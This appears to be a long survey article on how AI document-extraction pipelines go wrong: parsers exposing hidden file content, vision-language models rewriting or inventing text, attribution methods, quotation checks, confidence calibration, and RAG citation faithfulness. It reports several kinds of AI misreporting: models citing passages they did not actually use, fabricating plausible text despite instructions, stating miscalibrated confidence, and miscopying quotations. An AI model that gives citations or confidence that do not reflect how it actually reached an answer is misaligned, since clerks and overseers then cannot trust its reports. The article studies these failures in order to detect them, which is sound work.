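| Anthropic | Claude | 80% | Claude Code | 24% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 40% | Codex | 82% |
| Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | Copilot CLI | 86% |

Li designed every document so that the difference between what people see and what the model receives would matter, and used only a few documents per scenario, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary office work. The contrasts within a company are more informative. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, while Codex and Copilot CLI relied on the text from a standard parser.

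In a further experiment, Li isolated the cause by giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the same prompts and varying only the parsed text. One prompt asked for the total amount due on an invoice. With text from a common parser, all three models answered 1,000,000 in all ten trials. With text from a clean version of the document, they answered $1,000 every time. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the inflated total with the line items and concluded that they matched, because the parser had ignored the number format in the line items too. A sum check in the validation stage would pass for the same reason.

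Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a separate set of 210 documents and 21 mechanisms. Four services that directly accept Office files returned content that was not visible in Office in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service. Results also differed between interfaces that, according to the provider, used the same model.

Li's proposed remedy, Prism, rebuilds the visible version from the rules of the file format. It removes hidden text, applies number formats and includes the footers that belong to the page. Where the rules do not determine the layout, it renders the document in two programs, has a vision-language model read both images, and flags any disagreement. Prism reproduced what people see in all five scenarios. On 28 further documents, the three models gave the misleading answer all 84 times with ordinary parsed text and never with Prism's text.

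The rule-based component takes about half a millisecond per document, but rendering takes about 12 seconds, and nearly every presentation has to be rendered. When Li used Prism to check 193 harmless files, it flagged five, some of which contained real differences. The 28 further documents all used mechanisms that the rule-based component was built to handle, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds of divergence. That component does not yet cover chart text in spreadsheets, and it missed a piece of text too small to see.

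### Scans and page images

A scanned invoice contains no stored text, so software has to recognise the characters in the image. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies them mainly by their shapes, whereas a vision-language model generates the text and can produce words that are likely in context instead of the ones on the page.

Some of these errors occur where the page is unreadable. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on receipts, invoices and identity cards with blurred or covered fields. The correct answer left out any character that a person could not read. For the degraded characters, GPT-4o scored 36 out of 100 on similarity to the correct text, and a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 61. Those models are now old, but *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports that newer ones also supplied names, receipt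 numbers and totals for covered fields.

Models also change legible text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, printed 1,455 clean pages in which they had altered about 5% of the characters, turning "problem" into "prbolem", for example, and compared the transcriptions of 15 systems. Restoring the normal spelling accounted for none of the errors on scrambled English words by two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, and none by Gemini-3-Flash, but 24% of those by GPT-5.4-mini and 59% of those by olmOCR, a vision-language model specialised in documents. *PP-OCRv6* (2026), which presents a competing OCR system, also shows examples of GPT-5.5 making such corrections.

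Lee and colleagues also asked one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read a single highlighted word. About 4% of its answers were unrelated to the word, and most of those were another prominent word from the same page. A similar error on the sample invoice would put 1,910.00 beside "Total due", but the experiment altered words and does not show how often this happens with amounts. How much attention the model gave to the highlighted area did not predict whether it would change an altered word back to its normal spelling. A heat map centred on the right word is therefore weak evidence that the model read it correctly.

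Going back to traditional OCR can mean more character errors. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested traditional OCR and vision-language models on 175 degraded microfilm pages from Uruguay's dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.7% of characters wrong, compared with 5.7% for docTR and 11.9% for Tesseract. But the vision-language models sometimes added or substituted plausible words with no basis in the image, even though the prompt for the general-purpose models told them not to invent text and to mark illegible passages. Readers can miss a fluent but wrong name more easily than garbled letters, and such a mistake barely affects the error rate.

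### A faithful explanation of the wrong text

Suppose the supplier sends the sample invoice as a Word file with its labels and amounts in separate text boxes. On the page, "Total due" stands beside 1,190.00 at the foot, and "Account balance" stands beside 1,910.00 near the top. The parser outputs the boxes in the order in which the file stores them, and the model receives this:

Total due 1,910.00
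Account balance 1,190.00

The model returns 1910.00 and quotes "Total due 1,910.00". A software search of the parsed text finds an exact match for the quote. If deleting "Total due" from that text changes the answer, a feature attribution will rightly give the label a high score. The quote and the attribution are both faithful to the model's input, but the invoice contains no such line.

Because of this mistake, a clerk might believe that the supplier had charged 1,910.00, and an engineer might rewrite the field description even though the model had followed it correctly. The sum check would catch the error but would not show whether the supplier, the parser or the model was at fault. Attribution that also covers layout and the page image can account for more of the input, but it too explains only what the model received. Someone has to trace the quoted words back to the page to establish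 what appears on the invoice.

### What a parser can record

Word positions connect the parser's output to the original page. MinerU's *Output Files Documentation* describes an open-source parser that saves a rectangle for each block, line and smaller piece of text. On the sample invoice, the rectangles would show that "Total due" and 1,910.00 come from opposite ends of the page, but not whether the parser had read the characters correctly. Spreadsheet cells have no fixed page position, so for Excel files it is more useful to have the cell address and both the stored and displayed values.

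Recognition confidence scores can help locate smudged or faint characters. Microsoft's document service scores its transcription of each word. A low score for the total is a good reason to have a person check the invoice. A high score for 1,910.00 applies only to the transcription of the digits, which the software may have read correctly in the account box. Docling's *Confidence Scores* describes a parser that grades pages and whole documents instead, so a poor grade doesn't identify the doubtful word. In MinerU's sample output from its vision-language mode, the score field is empty, so a reviewer gets no warning in the mode more likely to replace the original text with plausible but wrong words.

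MinerU can also number the blocks in reading order on a copy of the page. A reviewer could then spot the problem by seeing the sequence jump from "Total due" to the account box. However, the numbers show the order the parser chose, and software cannot always tell which order a person would follow. Page breaks need particular care. Microsoft's *Analyze document API response* notes that the service does not support reading order across them.

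A list of omitted content would help if the supplier had put the total in the page footer. MinerU keeps a list of discarded blocks, including headers, footers and margin notes, but no parser can list text it failed to detect. Finding that text requires comparing the parser's output with the page image or with a second parser's output. For Office files, a log of the archive parts the parser opened would narrow the search. Li collected such logs from the parsers written in Python.

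Anyone who has the parser's version and settings can repeat a run and find out which values changed after an update. MinerU saves its version number and parsing mode. The Library of Congress' *ALTO Technical Metadata for Optical Character Recognition (OCR)* describes a format that has a section for processing information alongside the recognised text. A version number alone is not enough to explain a particular error. Users of the chat assistants in Li's tests have even less information, because the assistants do not show the parsed text and their makers can change the software without notice.

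Some of these records also improve decisions about which values need review. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for each value extracted by a vision-language model among the words found by OCR. A missing match suggested that the value was not on the page, and several matches made its source ambiguous. The system combined these results with legibility, the value's position in similar documents, arithmetic checks and agreement with a second model. It could flag 1,910.00 on the sample invoice because the account box is an unusual place for a total.

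Jin and colleagues measured how well each score separated correct values from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored 0.54 to 0.74, and the combined score 0.90 to 0.99. Asking a model five times and counting the matching answers did no better than its stated confidence, because many errors were the same each time. With a target of at most 10% errors among automatically approved fields, the system could approve 49% to 72% of fields using the combined score, compared with 0.1% to 7% using the models' own signals. A buyer paying invoices without review would probably want a target well below 10%.

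## Thirteen attribution methods tested on models that read page layout

Even when the parser's output matches the page, it doesn't show which parts led the model to its answer. Feature attribution methods score each part's influence on the answer, but different methods can score the same page differently. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of these methods on four models and eight document datasets, using 17 metrics.

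The models performed three tasks. In classification, they assigned a page to a type, such as letter or budget. In entity labelling, they gave each word a label, such as date or company. In question answering, they marked the first and last word of the answer in the text. Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, receive only words and their order. LiLT also receives each word's coordinates on the page, and LayoutLMv3 receives the coordinates and the page image. The extra information helps. On FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, LayoutLMv3 scored 88 out of 100 for labelling and BERT scored 65.

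To compare the methods, the researchers added up the scores within each word and each small square of the image. Where a method allowed it, they scored a word's text, its place in the sequence and its coordinates separately. Separate scores could help expose the unfaithful model described earlier, which takes the last amount on the page whatever its label, because hiding the position of 1,190.00 might change its answer.

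### How the methods calculate their scores

Occlusion hides a small part of the page at a time and records how far the probability of the model's answer falls. Suppose a model labels 1,190.00 as the invoice total with probability 0.90. Software slides a window two words wide along the end of the text, "VAT 19% 190.00 Total due 1,190.00", and replaces the words inside it with a neutral filler. The last four positions might give these results:

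| Hidden words | Probability of the label "total" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 19% 190.00 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 190.00 Total | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Total due | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| due 1,190.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A word's score is the average drop over the windows that covered it. "Total" gets (0.30 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.42, and "due" gets 0.47. The VAT amount gets 0.16, mostly because one of its windows also covered "Total". Saifullah and colleagues used windows of eight tokens that moved four tokens at a time, so one window could cover the whole phrase "Total due 1,190.00". Their occlusion scores therefore locate an influential area better than an influential word. Feature ablation, a related method in the test, replaces one word at a time.

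Integrated gradients starts from a blank version of the page and moves towards the real one in small steps. This is possible because each word reaches the model as a list of numbers, which software can change gradually. At every step, it calculates the gradient, the probability's sensitivity to each of these numbers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, defines the score of input number i as:

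Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real page, x′ is the blank one and F is the probability of the answer. As α rises from 0 to 1, the blank page turns into the real one. Software approximates the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps, 200 in this test. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the probability of "total" is 0.10 on the blank page and 0.90 on the real one, the scores add up to about 0.80.

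Simpler gradient methods use only the gradient at the real page, which can mislead when the model is confident. If the probability reaches 0.90 halfway along the path and then stays there, the gradient at the real page is zero, so every word scores zero even though together the words raised the probability by 0.80.

Raw attention uses the model's attention weights as scores. All four models are transformers, networks in which each token draws information from other tokens in proportions set by these weights. The model calculates the weights anyway, so the method needs only one run. However, a large weight does not prove that the information changed the answer. The method also cannot score inputs that lack their own tokens. In LayoutLMv3, only words and image squares have tokens, so coordinates get no score.

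LIME and KernelSHAP make many copies of the page (200 in this test) and replace a random selection of parts in each. They record the model's probability for every copy and fit a simple formula, called a surrogate, that predicts the probability from the parts left in place. The weights in the formula are the scores. KernelSHAP uses settings that make the scores approximate Shapley values, which are calculated from every combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and a page can have hundreds of parts, so 200 copies give only a rough estimate.

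### Choosing a baseline for missing information

To hide part of the input, a method must replace it with a baseline that represents its absence. Choosing a baseline is awkward for documents because words, positions and images each need their own. Setting a word's coordinates to zero, for example, could place it in the top left corner of the page instead of removing its position. If the altered page is unlike the model's training data, the probability may fall for that reason alone, and the method would wrongly attribute the drop to the loss of the hidden content. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examined this problem and compared several ways of replacing words.

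Saifullah and colleagues extended that approach to layout and images. They listed candidate baselines for each kind of input and tried every combination. Each time, they replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input's parts and measured how much the model's performance fell, using three different random selections. For each kind of input, they chose the candidate that reduced performance least on average. For LayoutLMv3, these were a special token that stands for a hidden word, a list of zeros for position, and an average image.

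They reasoned that every candidate baseline removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the altered page looking strange. This is sensible, but the rule cannot distinguish a baseline that looks natural from one that leaves some of the information in place, because both would do little damage.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Scores should predict how the output changes when part of the input is hidden, and the model's training should have included such gaps. A company could meet the second condition by hiding random words while training its own extraction model. If it rents a model instead, it cannot do this, so it should at least repeat the attribution with a different baseline and check whether the same words score highest.

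### Which methods did best

Nine of the 17 metrics concern faithfulness. One removes parts of the page from highest score to lowest and measures how quickly the probability falls compared with removal in random order. The eight metrics that don't concern faithfulness test formal properties such as completeness, how much a method concentrates its scores on a few parts, and how stable the scores are when the input changes slightly.

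| Criterion | Four highest-ranked methods |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |
| Concentration | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
| Stability | Attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers), raw attention, integrated gradients, occlusion |
| Formal properties | LIME, integrated gradients, raw attention, occlusion |

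Saifullah and colleagues judged occlusion the most reliable method overall. Raw attention also ranked well, but it cannot score every kind of input. Integrated gradients often spread its scores across the whole page, which made them hard to interpret. The simpler gradient methods came last on most metrics. Many differences in rank were not statistically significant, so the exact order is less well supported than the preference for occlusion.

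Occlusion's lead may also come partly from the tests, which hid parts of the page with the same baselines that the attribution methods used. One metric, faithfulness estimation, replaces each part in turn and checks whether the drops in probability match the scores. Feature ablation calculates almost exactly those drops, and occlusion calculates something similar. Both were far ahead of the other methods on this metric. Raw attention has no such advantage and still ranked near the top for faithfulness, so similarity to the tests does not fully explain the rankings. Using one baseline for the scores and another for the tests would show how much the shared baselines affect the results.

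Two metrics were unusable. Monotonicity starts with a blank page and restores its parts from the lowest attribution score to the highest. It gives 1 if the probability never falls along the way and 0 otherwise. Because even one small dip gives a 0, nearly every method got 0 most of the time. Infidelity adds random noise to the input and compares the change in the output with the change that the scores predict. It gave almost the same result for every method except the two based on attention. Neither metric agreed with the others.

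Several of the remaining faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Sufficiency measures how soon the answer recovers when the highest-scoring parts are restored first. Searches for the smallest piece of text that reproduces an answer use the same idea. The agreement among these metrics is reassuring, but they all depend on the same baselines and could share the same error.

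### Image or text?

The three leading methods gave different results for what LayoutLMv3 used to classify pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned tobacco industry documents. For each page, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10% of parts and counted how many were words, positions or pieces of the image.

| Method | Words | Place in sequence | Coordinates | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17% | not scored | not scored | 83% |
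| Occlusion | 19% | 9% | 13% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 55% | 7% | 21% | 18% |

Raw attention indicated that the model relied mostly on the image, while integrated gradients indicated that it relied mostly on text. An engineer deciding whether to stop supplying page images could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same model and pages, depending on the method. On Tobacco3482, a smaller collection of similar documents, integrated gradients instead favoured the image, which accounted for 74% of the top parts.

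One possible reason for the disagreement is that a page's words or its appearance alone is often enough to classify it. BERT, which takes only text as input, classified 90% of the RVL-CDIP pages correctly, compared with 94% for LayoutLMv3. If the words and the appearance both identify a page as a letter, hiding a few parts of either may barely change the model's output, and how credit is divided between them will depend on the method.

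A more direct check is to hide the whole image, then all the text, then both. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use this approach for models that generate text. They measure the drop D in the log-probability of the answer each time and calculate the contribution of the image as:

image = ½ × (D_image + D_both − D_text)

Suppose the drop is 0.2 with the image removed, 0.4 with the text removed and 3.0 with both removed. The image contributes ½ × (0.2 + 3.0 − 0.4) = 1.4, and the text contributes the remaining 1.6. The two matter about equally, although removing only one of them causes a small drop.

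Results agreed more closely on CORD, a set of receipts where the models labelled words. Occlusion and integrated gradients assigned practically no credit to the image, although raw attention assigned it 32%. The models' performance supports the lower figures, since LiLT, which receives no image, scored 96.9 out of 100 and LayoutLMv3 scored 97.0. On the FUNSD forms, however, LayoutLMv3 led by 12 points, even though only 7% of the parts that occlusion ranked highest came from the image. The two models also differ in design and training, so the gap doesn't prove the attribution scores wrong, but it is a good reason to test a model without images before removing them from a pipeline.

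### Finding accidental patterns in the data

Attribution can also help find patterns that a model should not have learned. Saifullah and colleagues took the top-scoring 1% of words on each page and counted which ones appeared most often for each type of document. Some were sensible, such as "Dear" and "Mr." for letters, but "Tobacco", "Cigarette" and "Healthy" also scored highly across several unrelated types. These words reflect where the collection came from and have no obvious connection to the type of document. A model that depends on them may do worse on files from another industry.

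Other suspicious words included "December" and "31." for financial reports in a different dataset. On the receipts, values such as 50,000 and 10% scored highly for some labels. If a model has learned that a common amount is usually a price, it may mislabel the same amount when it appears as a discount. No single explanation would reveal this problem, because any receipt might contain 50,000.

These lists are only a starting point. Words such as "the" and "of" dominated them, probably because they are so common, and the researchers did not adjust the counts for word frequency. A better measure would divide the number of times a word scored highly by the number of pages containing it. To test whether "Tobacco" affects the classification, an engineer could replace it with another industry's name and count how many pages change type.

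### What the explanations cost

Occlusion is slow because the model has to process the page again for every position of the window. But when a model labels every word at once, each altered page provides new probabilities for all the labels, so one set of runs is enough to explain them all. Compared with explaining each label separately, this made occlusion about 25 times faster on CORD, with 26 labels per receipt, and up to 189 times faster on FUNSD, with 179 labels per form. Gradient methods became only about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster because they still need a separate calculation for each label.

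For page classification, testing an explanation took about three seconds with metrics that remove parts in order of their scores, and 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with metrics that remove parts at random. The ordered tests cannot share runs because the order differs for every label. Three seconds may be longer than a user wants to wait, but a company could run the ordered tests only on a sample of documents when choosing a method.

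### From labels to generated answers

The four models in the comparison label a page or its words, or select a passage from the page. None of them generates text, so they cannot return an amount missing from the text they received. The ranking of the methods may therefore not hold for a language model that writes 1190.00 into a JSON record.

For a generated answer, the target is the probability of the whole token sequence, which is the product described earlier. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum.

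To score part of the input, software hides it, gives the model its original answer again instead of asking for a new one, and records the new probability of each piece of that answer. Suppose the model writes 1190.00 in three pieces, "1", "1" and "90.00", with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The probability of the whole answer is 0.72. If hiding "Total due" lowers only the middle probability, to 0.1, the total becomes 0.09 and the log-probability falls by about 2.1. The entire drop comes from the second digit, which distinguishes the correct total from the old balance of 1,910.00.

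Even the choice between a probability and its logarithm as the target can change the result. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to 120 questions and found a correlation of only 0.47 between the two targets' rankings of prompt tokens, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Completeness can also fail. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many components. As the method moves from the blank input to the real one, the model may switch components abruptly, and gradients do not capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically missed the actual change in output by 47%. The rankings were still better than random ones for 91% of the tokens in a deletion test, so scores that fail completeness can be useful.

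The methods also still disagree. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had language models write short biographies from lists of facts, a task similar to summarising a record, and compared which facts each method scored as most important to a sentence. When they ranked facts by removing one at a time, the top fact was among LIME's top two in 63% of cases, but among attention rollout's top two in only 13%.

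Attribution is also harder when a model reasons before answering, because a detail on the page may influence the answer through words the model wrote in between. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which an officer's cap matters to the answer. A method that measured only direct influence ranked the cap 164th among 176 image pieces. When the researchers also traced its influence through intermediate words such as "badge", the cap rose to second. Tracing indirect influence could also help when a model writes an invoice total in its reasoning and then copies it into the record, where the self-attribution fallacy is a risk.

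Some methods for generative models aim only to find supporting evidence. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) uses selected attention weights to locate the passage or image behind an answer in a long document. It took about 2 seconds per answer and was more accurate than having the same model write out its sources, which took 16 seconds. The test compared its choices with labelled evidence but did not check whether removing that evidence changed the answer.

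*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does check this. The researchers asked six generative models whether X-rays showed particular findings, and kept only the cases that the model answered correctly. They then edited the finding out of the area that experts had marked, and separately edited the rest of the image. They kept a case only if the first edit reversed the answer and the second did not. This left 3,940 cases with good evidence of where the model had found its answer.

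None of the 11 existing methods located these areas consistently. In the cases without written reasoning, the area that occlusion selected overlapped with the correct one by 20% on average (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover), compared with 13% for integrated gradients. But the researchers had used one fixed threshold to convert all scores into boxes. When they tuned the threshold for each method, both methods reached about 26%. Another method found almost all of every correct area, but only because it marked most of the image.

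Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, reached 38%. It hides a whole anatomical region, such as the left lung, and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Occlusion is similar but slides a small window across the image. An invoice also has natural regions, such as the account box, the table of items and the block of totals. Hiding each in turn would take only a few runs of the model, and a clerk would find "the answer depended on the account box" easier to check than a heat map. The experiment covered only X-rays, so someone would need to repeat it on invoices, with known changes to the amounts and labels, before relying on the method there.

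## SafePassage and citations: does quoted evidence show what the model used?

Feature attribution takes many extra runs or access to the model itself, and a clerk cannot easily check the scores it produces. Many extraction tools take a simpler approach and show a quotation from the document, or a box on the page, next to each value. A clerk who sees "Total due 1,190.00" beside the value 1190.00 can confirm it in seconds. But the model may have misquoted the page, and even if the quotation is accurate, the model may not have used that text to produce its answer.

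### How SafePassage checks a quotation

*SafePassage* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for models that a company rents without access to their internal activity. The paper defines a safe passage as text that exists in the document and supports the extracted value. The pipeline makes the model supply a passage with every value, then tests whether the passage meets both conditions.

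In the first step, the model fills in a schema where each item has a type, a value and a "context" field for text copied from the document. Because the value and context are separate, the model can return the value in whatever form later software needs. On the sample invoice, total_due would be 1190.00 and the context would be "Total due 1,190.00".

The second step searches the document for the context. An exact search would reject too many good quotations, because models alter text as they copy it. In Barrow and colleagues' tests, the models corrected misspellings and OCR errors, changed capital letters, dropped or added words, and once translated between "chambers" and "chambres". The best model, o4-mini, miscopied about 5% of its passages, and Llama 4 Scout miscopied 42%.

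SafePassage therefore uses the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which comes from molecular biology. It finds the stretch of the document that best matches the quotation, allowing for changed, missing and extra characters. If the aligned stretch is L characters long and M of them match, then:

score = M / L

The pipeline rejects any quotation that scores below 0.6. If the model adds a colon and writes "Total due: 1,190.00", 18 of the 19 characters match and the score is 0.95. If it misquotes the line as "Total due 1,910.00", 16 of the 18 characters still match position by position, so the quotation scores 0.89 and passes. A tolerance that suits a misspelled word in a sentence is far too loose for an amount, because swapping two digits changes its value.

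The third step can catch this mistake because it uses the text found in the document instead of the language model's copy. The scorer is a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, in this case that "total_due: 1910.00" follows from "Total due 1,190.00". It would also need to detect accurate quotations of the wrong line. If the language model returns 1910.00 with the context "Account balance 1,910.00", the quotation aligns perfectly with the document, and only the label "Account balance" shows the error.

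Another weakness of the formula is that L is the length of only the aligned part of the quotation. If the model invented the beginning of a quotation, the software may align only the genuine end, depending on how it penalises mismatches. Dividing M by the full length of the quotation would then lower the score. For amounts and dates, a pipeline could also require the digits to match exactly.

### What the test on refugee decisions found

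Barrow and colleagues tested the pipeline on AsyLex, a collection of Canadian refugee decisions. Nine language models extracted dates, judges, places, organisations and types of hearing from 1,000 documents. The researchers then labelled 1,500 of the extracted values by whether the accompanying text supported them, and compared the results of several scorers with these labels.

| Scorer | Share of its flags that were right | Share of unsupported values it caught |
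|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, a small inference model, without further training | 32% | 21% |
| HHEM 2.1, a hallucination detector | 80% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 78% |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on 500 human labels | 95% | 72% |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on GPT-4.1's labels, then on the human ones | 93% | 86% |

The best scorer costs about 1/2,000 as much per check as GPT-4.1, and the human labels took about two hours to produce. But the scorer was trained on the same kinds of field it was tested on. Without that training, the same small model missed four in five unsupported values. A buyer would therefore have to label some invoices before expecting similar results.

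Even with the strongest extraction model, o4-mini, about 5% of values lacked support. With nine values per document, that is roughly one unsupported value for every two documents. SafePassage can remove these values, but it cannot find values that the model left out.

These figures don't measure what the model relied on. In Barrow and colleagues' sample schema, the context comes after the value, so it cannot have influenced the value. The context may still identify the text that did, but the pipeline does not test whether it does.

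### Quotations, boxes and pages

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, interfaces that force a model's output to fit a schema returned no source locations by default. A developer can add a quotation field to the schema, as in SafePassage, but the model generates the quotation like any other text. Specialised extraction services can return page numbers and boxes marking the source text, although two cheaper versions of LlamaExtract, a LlamaIndex product, draw boxes around words only if the customer turns on an option.

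The locations are much less reliable than the values. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for a box only if the value was correct and the box overlapped sufficiently with one they had verified. The highest-ranked service, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, scored 95.6 out of 100 for values. On the documents with verified boxes, it scored 84.9 for finding the page and 46.4 for finding the words. A service from Datalab scored 48.5 for pages and 2.0 for words. LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaExtract, has an interest in the ranking but little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own boxes.

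*ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, reports a similar gap. The best model identified the right page 84.3% of the time, but the best average overlap between predicted and correct boxes was 14.4%. Correct text did not reliably come with a correct location, so a clerk who finds the box around the wrong line cannot conclude that the amount is wrong.

*VERDICT* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one system extracts the values, a second model looks for each value on the page and marks it with a box, and the software estimates separate probabilities that the value and the box are correct. A reviewer can then see which of the two to doubt. Because the second model had no part in the extraction, its box can support the value but cannot show where the first system found it.

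### Where confidence scores come from

Some confidence scores use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. In the earlier example, the model wrote 1190.00 in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The probability of the whole answer is 0.72, but averaging the logarithms gives a probability of about 0.90 per piece, which largely hides the uncertainty about the decisive second digit.

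Other systems ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates a written reason. Others run the same model several times, or several models once, and count how often the outputs agree. Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system can run several models in parallel. It raises the confidence score where they agree and sends disagreements to a person. Companies using it typically set the threshold for human review between 80% and 90%.

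Such a threshold has a clear meaning only if the scores are calibrated. Of all the values with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a system departs from this. Software sorts the values into bands by score and, for each band b, compares the average score with the share of values that are correct:

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average score_b|

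Here n_b is the number of values in the band and N is the total. If a system gives every value a score of 0.95 but only 75% are correct, the error is 0.20.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared these sources of confidence on 267 values that GPT-4o, by then an old model, had extracted from business invoices. About 27% of the values were wrong. The first column of figures shows how well each score separated correct values from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

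| Source of the score | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| The model's own statement | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Combined score after recalibration | 0.926 | 0.034 |

Token probabilities and stated confidence were so high that a cut-off of 0.5 on either would have approved every value. Agreement among five runs was better calibrated but crude, since five runs can produce only six scores. Kumar blames much of the problem on the documents. A model can assign high probability to the characters it writes even when it is copying a misread scan.

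The combined score comes from a classifier that Kumar trained on 40 signals, including OCR confidence and agreement with a second reading, in which the model lists the values it finds instead of filling in every field. The classifier ranked the values well, but its raw scores were badly calibrated, so Kumar corrected them using separate invoices with known answers. A buyer who applied an 80% threshold to the uncorrected scores would have misjudged how many errors to expect.

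Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy when the system approves the most confident 80% of values. This cannot be right, because if only 73.3% of all the values are correct, the best 80% can be at most 91.6% correct. Jin and colleagues' study at the Singapore bank supports his general finding, since it also found a combined score far more useful than the model's own confidence.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

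A confidence score estimates whether a value is right, and a quotation check tests whether the page supports it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model had relied on the source it cited. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a collection and a model answers from them with citations.

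Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement. They call it faithful if the model also received the passage and the passage had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had used the passage.

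Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. The model received real search questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers took a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The bare phrase gave the model no information, so they treated a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

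The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment behind these numbers tested how the model chose its citations, not where its answers came from. The model could have taken an answer from the right passage and then attached the citation by matching words. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing it, that adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer. They did not subtract the citations that the altered passages would have received anyway.

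Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and planted four consecutive words from its answer. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still among the passages.

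Words planted in relevant but previously uncited passages attracted 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. After planting, 79% to 90% of these still received a citation somewhere, but all of them had received one before, so this figure does not measure the effect of planting. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

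The lower rates do not prove that Wallat and colleagues' 57% was a measurement error, because the control for previously uncited passages is zero by design and the two experiments used different models, phrases and scoring rules. Khan and Bhuyan also raise a more charitable reading of both experiments. After the planting, the altered passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages may just be following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

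Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. The rewards did not depend on whether a citation named the passage the answer came from.

### Changing the facts in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers came from. They chose a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false number, and had relied on its memory if it repeated the original. The same test on the sample invoice would involve changing the printed total and checking whether total_due changes with it.

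They ran the test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The largest Qwen model relied on memory in 8.5% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and in 17.6% when it was more than a century away.

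The rates also depended on small details of the procedure. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. An inference model of the kind SafePassage uses could not distinguish the two groups. On Qwen2.5-7B, its score for the cited passage separated them at 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

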